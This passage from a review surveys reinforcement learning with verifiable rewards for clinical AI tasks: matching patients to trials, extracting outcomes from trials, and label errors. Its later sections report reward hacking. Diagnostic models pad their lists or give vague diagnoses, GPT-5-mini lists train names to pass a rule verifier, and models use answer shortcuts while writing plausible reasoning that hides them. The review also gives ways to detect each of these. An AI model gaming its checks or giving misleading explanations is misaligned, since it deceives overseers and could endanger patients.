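The best untrained model, o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 39.60%, but that comparison dates from early 2025. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) used supervised training on the same 2021 data and tested on 50 new synthetic patients from TREC 2022. It left out the irrelevant trials, which makes the task easier. Its best model distinguished eligible from excluded patients with 81.84% accuracy, while always answering "eligible" would score 56.47%. The study did not try reinforcement learning,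 so it is unclear whether RLVR would improve a supervised model of that quality.

### "Not documented" and "not met"

Some of the TREC labels are plainly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found 54 "eligible" labels in the 2021 data, about 1% of the total, and another 82 in the 2022 data, where the patient's age or sex contradicted the trial's limits. A few lines of code can find such errors, but contradictions with the other criteria are harder to spot.

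Missing information is a bigger problem. TREC's *2nd Call for Participation* defines "not relevant" as covering patients without sufficient information to qualify, and reserves "excludes" for patients whom a trial explicitly rules out. A patient with the wrong disease and a patient whose kidney test result nobody recorded can therefore get the same label. The reward does not distinguish between them, even though a recruiter can rule out the first patient but should order a blood test for the second.

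Patient notes often lack the information needed to judge a criterion. In the TrialGPT test examples that He and colleagues used, 243 of 774 criteria had the label "insufficient information". The same label applied to 142 of 322 questions about real hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. Of the two models they compared, Qwen Flash recognized only 9.9% of those 142 cases when it answered questions in batches, while JEV recognized 56.3%.

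How to interpret missing information also depends on what is missing. If a patient's notes do not mention a major bleed, she probably hasn't had one, because a doctor would have written it down. But if they do not mention her kidney function, perhaps nobody measured it. The TrialGPT labels allow some inferences from missing information, while some MIMIC questions come with explicit default rules. "Not met" can therefore be correct in one dataset and wrong in another, even when the notes omit the same information. A team has to decide how to treat missing information before it writes labels, and include that rule in the prompt. Otherwise, the model has to learn the rule from the rewards.

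Training on short synthetic notes gives a model little practice with the gaps in real records. In *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling for Scalable Patient-Trial Matching*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched the records of people screened at the Mayo Clinic for the criteria of five dementia-related trials. Basic demographic details were always available, but the searches found no usable results for the cognitive and genetic tests among the inclusion criteria. Labels that depend on those tests must come from a source other than the routine record.

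Even experts reading the same real notes disagree. Li and colleagues also used a dataset called n2c2, in which two medical experts judged 13 criteria for 288 patients with diabetes. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

When patient information is missing, a better approach is to ask for it. In *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, Kern cites earlier studies in which trial-matching systems could not classify 20% to 25% of patients because data were missing or ambiguous, so staff had to review those cases by hand. Kern's system, TrialTriage, extracts seven facts from each case, applies fixed rules, and emails the investigator when a fact is missing. It classified all 90 test cases correctly, but language models had generated those cases from the same seven criteria, so the result mostly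 shows that the software works as intended. Even then, Kern had to correct the rules when "pancreatic cancer" failed to match "pancreatic adenocarcinoma". In a small test of the emails, Kern played the investigator and supplied the missing facts for four of six ambiguous cases, and the system then classified those four as eligible.

### VERDICT: leaving the logic to a solver

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that separates reading the text from deciding eligibility. A language model first translates each criterion into a formal condition, such as "age is at least 65", and looks for the relevant value in the patient's notes. It marks the value as observed if the notes contain it, imputed if a stated policy supplies a default, and unresolved otherwise.

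An SMT solver then decides whether the patient is eligible by checking whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. The solver can assign unresolved facts any values that would make the patient eligible, and VERDICT lists these as assumptions. It also reports a smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

The 79-year-old woman's age, atrial fibrillation and kidney result are observed. If the notes do not mention a major bleed, a policy could impute that there was none. Whether the investigator sees some other danger is unresolved. The solver would find her eligible on the assumption that the investigator sees none, and VERDICT could report that a kidney result below the limit would reverse the decision.

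The solver's conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the formal conditions and the patient's values, but the translation from ordinary language can still be wrong. On 363 pairs from TREC 2021, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best system that used the same model without a solver. Other matchers applied policies on missing facts inconsistently. Even when the researchers applied the policy to each criterion for them, those systems reached the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

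The 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with TREC say a lot about the labels:

| Cause of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing facts differently from TREC | 31 |
| TREC judged relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| VERDICT misread the text | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced a criterion that no chart can settle | 3 |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 |

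Only ten disagreements came from misreading, and another 45 from differences of convention. A reward based on TREC's labels would penalise both in the same way, so a model trained on it could improve its score by learning TREC's conventions without reading patients' notes any better.

VERDICT suggests a narrower use for RLVR. A team could leave the logic to a solver and reward the model for finding the right value for each condition, or for correctly reporting that the notes do not contain it. People would still have to label those values, but the labels would record facts in the notes rather than someone's overall decision about eligibility.

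### Eligible, but not suitable

In *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that requiring a 100% match often excludes patients whom a trial site would consider. They cite one study in which giving more weight to the important criteria produced better matches. A site cannot enroll a patient who does not meet the protocol's criteria, but it can recheck a result, interpret an unclear criterion or wait until the patient qualifies.

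Fang and colleagues describe a case from a cancer center in Chicago, where a board of specialists reviewed suggestions from TrialGPT 2.0. One patient's record showed earlier chemotherapy, so the system rejected a trial that was only for untreated patients. The specialists knew that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the patient's lung tumors for the spread of a different cancer. The lung cancer was effectively untreated, so the board kept the trial as an option.

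More often, the board turned down trials that the patient could have joined. Over six months, TrialGPT 2.0 suggested 339 trials for 27 cases. The specialists judged 12 of the trials ineligible and recommended 45. The remaining 282, or 83.2%, were "eligible but not recommended". Some patients were too frail for an intensive treatment, and for others the standard treatment looked better. The suggestions were still valuable, since the system alone found 37 of the 54 trials that the board finally recommended. But this is one cancer board, and the proportions could be very different for a trial of a blood-pressure drug.

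A reward for eligibility would give the 45 recommended trials and the 282 others the same score. A team could use the board's recommendations as labels instead, but the model would then learn to predict that board's preferences.

The anticoagulant trial leaves some of this judgement to the investigator, who has to decide whether the 79-year-old woman's two falls should exclude her. If the investigator accepts her, the woman still has to decide whether a possibly better drug is worth the extra clinic visits and the risk of a bleed.

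## Extracting outcomes from published trials

Before reviewers can combine the results of several trials, they have to copy the numbers out of each paper. This task probably suits RLVR better than any other in clinical research. The required numbers, such as the number of strokes in the control arm, are usually in the paper, a program can compare two numbers instantly, and people have already done much of the copying by hand. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health care, presents the numbers in forest plots, charts with one row for each study. A row typically gives the events and patients in each arm, the estimated effect and its confidence interval. Each row can therefore serve as a label, produced independently of the model, for the paper its numbers came from.

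### Training on Cochrane's numbers

Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*, built 2,072 examples from the forest plots of 104 Cochrane reviews. A program read the numbers off each plot, and the team paired them with the full text of the corresponding study, which averaged about 12,000 tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 1,864 of the examples and kept 208 for validation.

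The prompt specifies a comparison, such as a drug against placebo, and an outcome. The model first decides whether the outcome is binary (each patient either has the event or does not) or continuous, like blood pressure. For a binary outcome, it extracts four values, the number of events and the total number of patients in each arm. For a continuous outcome, it extracts six, the mean, standard deviation and group size for each arm. A separate program then calculates the effect and its confidence interval, and determines whether the study favors one arm or is inconclusive.

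The reward is

$$R=0.8\,\frac{1+c}{1+n}+0.1\,F+0.1\,T$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $c$ is how many the model got right. The extra 1 is credit for choosing the right type of outcome. If the type is wrong or the parser cannot read the answer, the whole first term is zero. $F$ is 1 if the answer follows the required data format, and $T$ is 1 if the reasoning is in its marked place. Whole numbers must match exactly and decimals must be within 0.001 of the label, so a correct answer can fail if the reviewer rounded a mean.

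The model learned the two formats quickly, while its score for correct values rose more slowly and kept rising. When the team gave the three parts equal weight, performance got worse.

Pronesti and colleagues trained one copy of the model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per example, and another with SFT. For the SFT copy, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the explanations after seeing the correct numbers. They tested both copies on CochraneForest, a set of 725 questions from 48 reviews, whose studies they had removed from the training data. They also tested both on 413 questions that other researchers had prepared from 120 randomized trials. In the table, an exact match means that every value in the answer is correct, and all figures are percentages.

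| Model | Exact match, CochraneForest | Correct conclusion, CochraneForest | Exact match, second set | Correct conclusion, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14.9 | 69.7 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SFT | 28.4 | 74.5 | 30.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR | 42.2 | 81.6 | 41.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 42.5 | 82.2 | 35.1 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, untrained | 44.3 | 82.4 | 33.6 | 70.3 |

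On both sets, RLVR raised exact match about twice as much as SFT did. After RLVR, the small model scored close to a model 58 times its size on CochraneForest and well above it on the second set. The second result is more impressive because different people wrote those labels, so the model could not have scored well just by learning Cochrane's habits. But the large models date from 2024, so the comparison does not show that a small trained model would beat a current large one. The trained model also got at least one value wrong on more than half of the questions.

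The outcome numbers are mostly in tables, but a model also needs the surrounding text. The RLVR model reached the correct conclusion for 73.1% of the CochraneForest questions when given only the tables, and for 65.8% when given only the text. It did worst, at 59.2%, when a search system selected ten passages for it.

In one published example, the models had to give the number of serious adverse events in each arm of a trial of the drug belimumab. The trial's paper reports these only as percentages, 16.2% of the 111 patients on the drug and 19.5% of the 113 on placebo. The SFT model reasoned about deaths instead, then answered 10 and 5, which did not follow from its reasoning. The RLVR model worked from the percentages and answered 17 and 22. Pronesti and colleagues present this as correct, but 16.2% of 111 rounds to 18, so either the model or the stored label seems to be off by one.

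The team also read the reasoning behind 132 numbers extracted from 30 studies. The RLVR model had sound reasoning and the right number in 81 cases, compared with 58 for the SFT model. The RLVR model's reasoning referred to data or results that were not in the paper in 5 cases, compared with 20 for the SFT model. The reward did not assess the reasoning, so sound reasoning presumably became more common because it led to correct numbers more often. In another 37 cases, the RLVR model gave a wrong number despite sound reasoning. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could easily miss those errors.

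### Adding RLVR after fine-tuning on the same labels

Pronesti and colleagues tested RLVR as an alternative to SFT. A team that has already fine-tuned a model on its labels may gain much less from adding RLVR. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested RLVR after fine-tuning in *ChestPheNoT*, using chest X-ray reports, which pose a similar extraction problem. For each of 13 possible findings, such as pneumonia, the model must report whether the radiologist described it as present, absent or uncertain, and quote the supporting text.

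CheXbert, an existing program, labelled the findings in 22,000 training reports, and a 72-billion-parameter model proposed the quotations. After SFT, the team ran GRPO with a reward that mainly measured agreement with CheXbert's labels and gave some credit for a valid format. An answer with no findings received no reward if CheXbert had listed any. Without that rule, the model could have gotten the format credit by listing no findings for any report.

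The next table shows how well the models detected findings that were present, using labels written by people. The figures are F1 scores after SFT and then after GRPO.

| Model size | Same source and labelling scheme | Same source, different scheme | Different institution and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83.0 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 79.9 | 75.2 → 78.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 83.7 → 84.0 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 79.6 → 81.1 |
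| 3 billion | 84.2 → 84.2 | 79.8 → 81.3 | 82.3 → 84.6 |

GRPO added almost nothing on reports like the training data. It helped a little when the reports or the labelling scheme changed, but each figure comes from a single training run. The largest model's gain at the other institution had a 95% interval of −0.1 to 4.6 points. Yu and colleagues call GRPO an optional refinement.

The lack of improvement on familiar reports is unsurprising, because the model had already trained on CheXbert's labels during SFT and GRPO then rewarded it for reproducing them. Neither stage could teach it where CheXbert was wrong. GRPO's benefit on unfamiliar reports is harder to explain. The reward also did not depend on whether the quotations supported the findings, and a GPT-4.1 judge rated the quotations about as relevant after GRPO as before.

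### A wrong number that earns 0.84

Suppose a small trial reports strokes in 12 of 100 patients on a new drug and 20 of 100 on the usual one. The risk ratio is 0.12/0.20, or 0.60. Pronesti and colleagues' program would calculate the 95% confidence interval on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln(0.60)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}-\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{100}}$$

Converted back, the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.16. It includes 1, so the trial is inconclusive.

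If the model misreads 20 as 30, the risk ratio becomes 0.40, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.74. The trial now appears to show that the drug prevents strokes. But three of the four values are right, so the reward is still high:

$$0.8\times\frac{1+3}{1+4}+0.1+0.1=0.84$$

Misreading 20 as 21 would do little harm, since the ratio would be 0.57 and its interval, 0.30 to 1.10, would still include 1. That answer also receives a reward of 0.84. If both mistakes appeared in the same group of rollouts, GRPO would give them the same advantage.

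Partial credit does help a model learn from difficult papers, though. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of getting every value right for one paper. With an all-or-nothing reward, about 85% of its groups of 16 rollouts would contain no fully correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Partial credit lets training favor an answer with three correct values over an answer with one.

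Partial credit had a modest measured benefit over an all-or-nothing reward. On CochraneForest, the untrained model reached the correct conclusion 69.7% of the time, compared with 79.7% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 81.6% after training with partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) provides further evidence from outside medicine. It compared three rewards for a very small model that answers questions using a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in all three repetitions of the experiment, even when exact match was the measure of success.

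Pronesti and colleagues calculated an error impact rate, the share of extraction errors that change a study's conclusion. On CochraneForest, the rate was 0.39 for the untrained model, 0.29 after SFT and 0.24 after RLVR. On the second test set, the corresponding rates were 0.50, 0.36 and 0.28. The RLVR model made fewer errors, and a smaller share of them changed the conclusion, although the reward did not distinguish such errors from others.

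Teams should count the flipped conclusions as well as the share of errors that flip one, because the share can mislead on its own. A model that makes 10 errors, 5 of which flip a conclusion, has a rate of 0.50. A model that makes 100 errors on the same studies, 24 of which flip a conclusion, has a rate of only 0.24 but flips nearly five times as many conclusions.

A reward could give more weight to consequential errors. The simplest way, though a crude one, is to add a bonus when the model's numbers lead to the same conclusion as the label's. In the stroke example, misreading 20 as 22 would still get the bonus because the trial remains inconclusive, but misreading it as 23 would not, because the trial then looks positive. If the model swaps the two arms, the risk ratio becomes 1.67, with an interval from 0.86 to 3.22. This result is also inconclusive, so the model would get the bonus even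 though it reversed the direction of the effect.

A smoother bonus would measure how far the model's risk ratio, $\text{RR}$, is from the label's, $\text{RR}^*$:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln \text{RR}-\ln \text{RR}^*|}{s}\right)$$

Here $s$, about 0.34, is the standard error of the label's log risk ratio (the square root in the interval calculation). An extraction that misread 20 as 21 would get a bonus of 0.87, one that misread it as 30 would get 0.30, and one that swapped the arms would get 0.05. The standard error is smaller in large trials, so the same proportional mistake would reduce the bonus more. This is reasonable because large trials usually have more influence on a meta-analysis.

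The reward would still need to check the individual values. For example, 6 strokes among 50 patients and 10 among 50 also give a ratio of 0.60, but with a much wider confidence interval. The bonus would also need a rule for arms with no events, where the logarithm is undefined. Pronesti and colleagues did not test a reward like this, so its effect on training is unknown.

### Which number to extract

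*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that data extraction for a meta-analysis requires both finding a result and keeping it linked to the right study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis. In its system, a language model interprets the text, while programs handle calculations, fixed rules and source checks.

A model can read a trial correctly and still fail the verifier because it chose a different time point from the reviewers. Pronesti and colleagues prompt the model to use the time point closest to the one of interest, or otherwise the latest available. Suppose the large anticoagulant trial reports strokes after one year and after three, and the reviewers used the one-year figures because the two smaller trials lasted only a year. If the question mentions only "stroke", a model that follows the instructions will give the three-year figures, and the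 verifier will mark them wrong. The model is given only the large trial, so it can't take the length of the other two into account.

Taking a number from the wrong analysis can also change the conclusion. That trial's main result, 84 strokes against 118, gave a risk ratio of 0.71 and an interval that stayed below 1. If the model takes the control-arm count of 109 from the analysis of patients who kept taking their tablets, and everything else from the main analysis, the ratio becomes 0.77 with an interval from 0.58 to 1.02, which makes a positive trial look inconclusive. Checking that each number appears in the paper would not catch this error, because 109 does appear there.

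A team can avoid many of these problems by specifying the time point and analysis in the question, but a person then has to choose them for every review.

Sometimes the number is not in the paper, and reviewers have to ask the investigators for it. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not flag missing values. Their reward does not encourage this, since an answer in the right format with the right type of outcome earns 0.36 even if all four numbers are wrong. One remedy would be to train on papers that lack the number, with "not reported" as the label.

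Someone also has to decide which outcomes are worth extracting. For *EvidenceOutcomes*, Zhou, Newbury and colleagues (2025) marked the phrases that name clinically meaningful outcomes in 640 abstracts of randomized trials. They consulted clinicians, wrote 15 rules and revised them after practice rounds. They report agreement between annotators as 0.76 in the paper's abstract, while the average kappas for the two batches they measured were 0.75 and 0.74. This agreement is good, but the annotators had trained together on the same rules.

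Agreement was much lower between datasets with different labeling rules. For 140 of the abstracts, Zhou and colleagues compared their labels with those in an older collection, EBM-NLP. The two sets shared 606 outcomes, while 650 appeared only in the new labels and 695 only in the old ones. A model they trained on data labeled under the new rules had an F1 score of 0.69 against the new labels but only 0.26 against the old ones.

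Some of the differences are about wording. The older rules leave out words such as "reduced", although a trial's endpoint can be a reduction in cholesterol of at least 50%. Other differences are about what counts as an outcome. A verifier built on either set would reward a model for following that set's rules. Neither set ranks the outcomes, so a model could learn to find every outcome without learning which matters most to patients.

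### Searching, screening and summarizing

A systematic review also involves finding studies, choosing which to include and drawing a conclusion. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built from 422 published meta-analyses, found that AI systems still fall short on several parts of this process. TrialPanorama, the source of the trial-design questions, has separate tasks for searching, screening and summarizing, with labels that mostly record what reviewers decided.

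In the search task, the model reads a review's background, aims and selection criteria, then writes a query for PubMed. The score is the share of the review's included studies that appear among the first 100 or 500 results. For a review of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine that included 12 studies, a query that found three of them in the first 100 results would score 25%. The best of the five general models in the 2025 tests, o3-mini, averaged 27.6% for the first 100 results and 37.8% for the first 500.

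TrialPanorama's developers later used RLVR on this task after SFT. Their abstract lists the relative improvements over a 70-billion-weight model for all eight tasks together, without matching figures to tasks. Six of the nine figures match the scores on the design tasks, which leaves 67.6%, 20.7% and 18.1% for searching, screening and summarizing. The 67.6% almost certainly belongs to search, because an improvement of that size would push accuracy on either of the other two tasks above 100%. If it refers to the first 100 results, the search score rose from 25.1% to about 42%. That would be a big improvement, though it combines the effects of SFT and RLVR. Relevant studies that the reviewers missed also don't count toward the score, although finding them would be one of the most useful things a search model could do.

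For screening, the model reads a review's criteria and the titles and abstracts of up to ten studies, then decides whether to include each one. The rejected studies are difficult cases because the reviewers considered them before listing them as excluded. Accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 71.6% in the 2025 tests. Some errors may be unavoidable, since reviewers often exclude a study only after reading the full paper, and the reason may not be in the abstract.

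Rewarding accuracy would also treat both kinds of screening mistake as equally bad. Wrongly including a study wastes some of a reviewer's time, but wrongly excluding one may lose a trial that would have changed the review's conclusion. A team could give more weight to finding eligible studies, as long as it also limited how many studies the model could keep.

The summarizing task is multiple choice. GPT-4o wrote a question and several possible conclusions from the abstract of each Cochrane review. The model under test reads the abstracts of the studies included in the review and picks a conclusion. Llama-70B had the highest accuracy in the 2025 tests, at 78.8%, while o3-mini scored 72.7% despite leading on search and screening.

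One question is about hospital bed rest for pregnant women whose babies may be growing too slowly. The correct option is that bed rest made no significant difference compared with care outside the hospital. The verifier rewards that option whether the model's reasoning is that the two kinds of care work equally well or that the studies were too small to tell, but a doctor would need to know which is true. The trial with 12 strokes against 20 also found no significant difference, but its results are compatible with anything from a 69% reduction in risk to a 16% increase.

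## How training on labels goes wrong, and how to detect it

A rising reward means that a model's outputs match the labels more often. The model may be getting better at the task, or it may be learning the labels' mistakes, exploiting a gap in the verifier, or taking risks that barely affect the score. A team that knows what to look for can usually catch these faults with tests that take fairly little effort.

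### Wrong labels

Software produced the original labels in MedCalc-Bench. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and a script calculated the answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes how Ye, Tawfik and colleagues at Stanford checked the labels in three stages.

First, five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each test label along with its derivation. At least four of the five runs found a clinically significant error in 279 of the 1,047 labels, or 26.6%. Next, five new runs calculated each answer from the note and the question alone. They agreed sufficiently on 887 questions. Their answer differed from the label by more than 5% on 220 of these, and they marked another 66 as having no valid answer. Those 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. The two estimates are close, but the same model produced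 both, so a scoring rule that Gemini consistently misapplies could have distorted both.

Three physicians then answered 50 of the questions with the largest disagreements, one physician per question. Their answers matched the recalculated label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. The team chose these questions for their large disagreements, so the 20% match rate greatly understates how accurate the original labels are overall. The recalculated labels are not fully reliable either, since 13 of the 50 did not match the physician's answer.

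Some errors affect a single patient. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a hemoglobin value as albumin, giving a physiologically impossible level. Other errors affect a whole type of question. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code. For example, because of a misspelled variable name, the code for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score based on a patient's other illnesses, never gave points for liver disease.

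Systematic label errors probably do more damage in training than random ones. Suppose a random error makes a label give a creatinine clearance of 61.3 when the right answer is 25.2. The model will almost never answer 61.3, so it learns almost nothing from the question. But if the labels consistently leave out liver disease, the model can learn to leave it out too, because on those questions the faulty answer earns the reward that the correct one should get.

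Ye and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by training two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and one with the recalculated labels. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy with the original labels averaged 38.4% on those questions and the copy with the recalculated labels averaged 51.9%. On all 887 test questions, graded against the recalculated labels, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second scored 71.4%.

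The comparison with the physicians' answers is more convincing, because the larger test's labels come from the same source as one model's training labels. However, that comparison uses only 50 questions. The published 95% interval for the gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, looks too narrow for so few questions and probably reflects variation between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). On MedQA and two newer versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage shrank to about one point. The copy trained on the original labels also improved by ten points on the physicians' answers, so the wrong labels limited its progress but didn't prevent it.

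When labels are bad, strong models often all seem to level off at about the same score. In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels. Ye and colleagues estimate that those labels understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. The best test is to have someone work out the answer without seeing the label. If the note can't support an answer, Ye and colleagues suggest changing the label to "not available" instead of deleting the question, so that training rewards the model for declining to guess. The prompt must then allow that answer.

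### Reward hacking in diagnosis

Training can go wrong even when every label is right. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights trained on 959 pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and microscope findings, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, requests further tests, and gives a final diagnosis once it has the results. A larger language model acts as the verifier, checking whether the list includes the labelled diagnosis.

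The team found two ways a model could raise its score without diagnosing better. It could add rare diseases to its list for every case, or give diagnoses so vague that the verifier accepted them as matches for many diseases. Some of the invented diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex.

Padding the list pays under a simple reward. If the reward is 1 whenever the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, and a certain tumor is the right diagnosis in 1% of cases, adding that tumor to every list can raise the average reward by up to 0.01 and costs nothing. Hua and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on the position $i$ of the right diagnosis and the length $n$ of the list:

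$$R_d=\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-j/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.8 for the first list. A correct diagnosis earns 1 if it is the only one listed, 0.71 if it comes first of five, and 0.005 if it comes last of five. When the model had test results, they raised $\tau$ to 1.5, which favors short lists more strongly.

They also subtracted 0.3 when the verifier detected hacking. It checked for diagnoses that were vague or that conflicted with the facts of the case or with basic medical knowledge. To detect vagueness, it compared each diagnosis with the diseases rejected in the original case report. A diagnosis such as "malignant lesion" is vague because it might match most of them. Only 384 of the 959 cases came with a list of rejected diseases, so some vague answers may have gone undetected.

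With a reward of 0 or 1, the trained model listed 9.56 diagnoses on average, close to the limit of ten. With the ranked reward, it listed 7.39, and the list still included the right diagnosis slightly more often (64.8%, compared with 62.4%). The accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. This comparison varied the ranking, so it doesn't show how much the 0.3 penalty contributed.

An easy way to detect padding is to compare how often each diagnosis appears on the model's lists with how often it is the label. If a disease is the label in 1% of cases but appears on 60% of the lists, the model is probably exploiting the reward.

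Vague wording can easily fool a language model used as a verifier. Lin and colleagues used a plain program instead for EHRMind, and describe rule-based rewards as "immune to reward hacking". Yet later in the paper they suggest that the model may have hacked the reward when predicting heart attacks, by using "shallow decision rules". A program that compares one digit with another isn't affected by clever wording, but it gives full reward for a correct prediction even if the model predicts a heart attack for every patient over 70 with chest pain.

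The paper's evidence of shallow rules is thin. It uses them to explain why an SFT warm-up did not help on this task, but balanced accuracy was 68.17% without the warm-up and 67.44% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Logic puzzles provide much clearer evidence that a model can exploit a rule-based verifier. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, described a set of trains to various models, told them which trains were heading east, and asked for a rule that explained the direction. A good answer would be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier was a program that checked whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the puzzle. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check but can't be used to predict the direction of a new train.

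To catch such answers, the team renamed the trains and left their other properties unchanged, so that a real rule would still work but a list of names would fail. GPT-5-mini gave 84 such answers at its high reasoning setting, 32 at medium and none at low. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which the team classes as models without RLVR, gave none. These models differ in many other ways, but the team also trained two identical models with different verifiers. The model trained with a verifier that used the original names increasingly gave such answers, while the one trained with new names did not.

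### Explanations that shrink or mislead

Lin and colleagues took the heart attack task and three others from EHRSHOT, a benchmark of structured hospital records. The model read a patient's diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results in order, then predicted whether a disease would appear within a set period. The table shows balanced accuracy as a percentage, where guessing scores 50.

| Disease | Starting model | RLVR alone | SFT alone | SFT, then RLVR |
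|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 45.50 | 68.17 | 64.00 | 67.44 |
| High cholesterol | 45.79 | 59.91 | 58.64 | 62.50 |
| High blood pressure | 48.75 | 60.43 | 60.11 | 65.45 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 54.76 | 81.79 | 69.90 | 80.41 |

RLVR alone was more accurate than SFT alone on every disease, though only barely for high blood pressure. Adding the warm-up before RLVR raised accuracy by a few points on cholesterol and blood pressure and lowered it by about a point on the other two diseases. Overall, the two recipes that used RLVR had similar accuracy.

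Their explanations differed much more. With RLVR alone, the model wrote much shorter explanations on all four tasks. In one pancreatic cancer case, its explanation was generic, while the model with the warm-up connected its prediction to a CT scan and an examination of the bile and pancreatic ducts. This is probably because the reward depends only on a yes or no answer, so training does nothing to preserve reasoning that the prediction doesn't need. With the warm-up, the model learned to write longer explanations before RLVR and kept writing them afterward.

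For each of the four diseases, GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of explanations and preferred those from the model with the warm-up. A GPT model had written the warm-up examples, so GPT-4o may favor their style, which weakens this evidence.

A model that gives short explanations has not necessarily learned a bad rule. When Lin and colleagues trained only on high cholesterol, the RLVR models generalized to the other diseases better than an SFT model did. The RLVR models may have learned something useful about reading hospital records, but a crude rule, such as answering "yes" for anyone with many illnesses, would also generalize.

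A long explanation doesn't prove good reasoning either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave models shortcuts on mathematics and programming problems. In one experiment, each question's number was its answer. In another, the verifier accepted any answer divisible by 5. The models learned to use these shortcuts but still wrote plausible working. When GPT-4o read a 3-billion-weight model's working to detect the shortcuts, its F1 scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 across six settings.

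The researchers did better by measuring how early the model settled on its answer. They cut off its reasoning after each step and checked how concentrated its predictions for the final answer were. When the model used a shortcut, it often settled on an answer near the start. This method had F1 scores from 0.63 to 0.91 in the same settings.

In medicine, early confidence would be harder to interpret, since some diagnoses are obvious from the first line. Removing a suspected shortcut is a more direct test. For example, a record used to predict pancreatic cancer might already list an appointment with a pancreatic surgeon. Deleting that entry will show how much the prediction depends on it.

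### The right action by an unsafe route

A doctor rarely starts with all the relevant facts and has to decide what to ask and when to stop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks that require a model to do the same:

- Refilling a prescription: the model can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, before it approves, changes or refuses the refill, or refers the case.
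- Assessing chest or abdominal pain: the model can ask about 18 findings, then chooses among five actions that range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment.
- Dosing an anticoagulant: the model can ask about six findings, then chooses no treatment, a reduced dose or a full dose, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

A simulator answers each question with "present" or "absent". The score for a case is

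$$R=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value that Murphy and Saenz assigned to action $a$ for a patient whose hidden risk is $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore scores 0.81.

The simulator's probabilities are all set in advance, so a program can calculate the best possible strategy, called the oracle. The oracle works out how each possible answer would change the best action, and stops asking when no remaining question is worth the 0.03 penalty. On the pain task, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

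MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, was trained with GRPO on 300 generated cases per task and tested on 60 new ones. Training began with an outcome reward, which depends only on how the case ends. This was the score $R$, given once at the end of the conversation. For one test patient with high-risk abdominal pain, the oracle asks about four findings, starts emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to the hospital, which scored 0.17.

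The next table gives the results for the pain task. A moderate-risk case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's score.

| Training | Average score, all cases | Average score, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
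| Separate rewards for asking and deciding | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The outcome reward raised the average score while the score on high-risk cases fell. Asking fewer questions, by about 0.7 per case, accounts for 0.02 of the 0.034 gain. The decline on high-risk cases lowers the average by only 0.002 because the test set has only two such cases.

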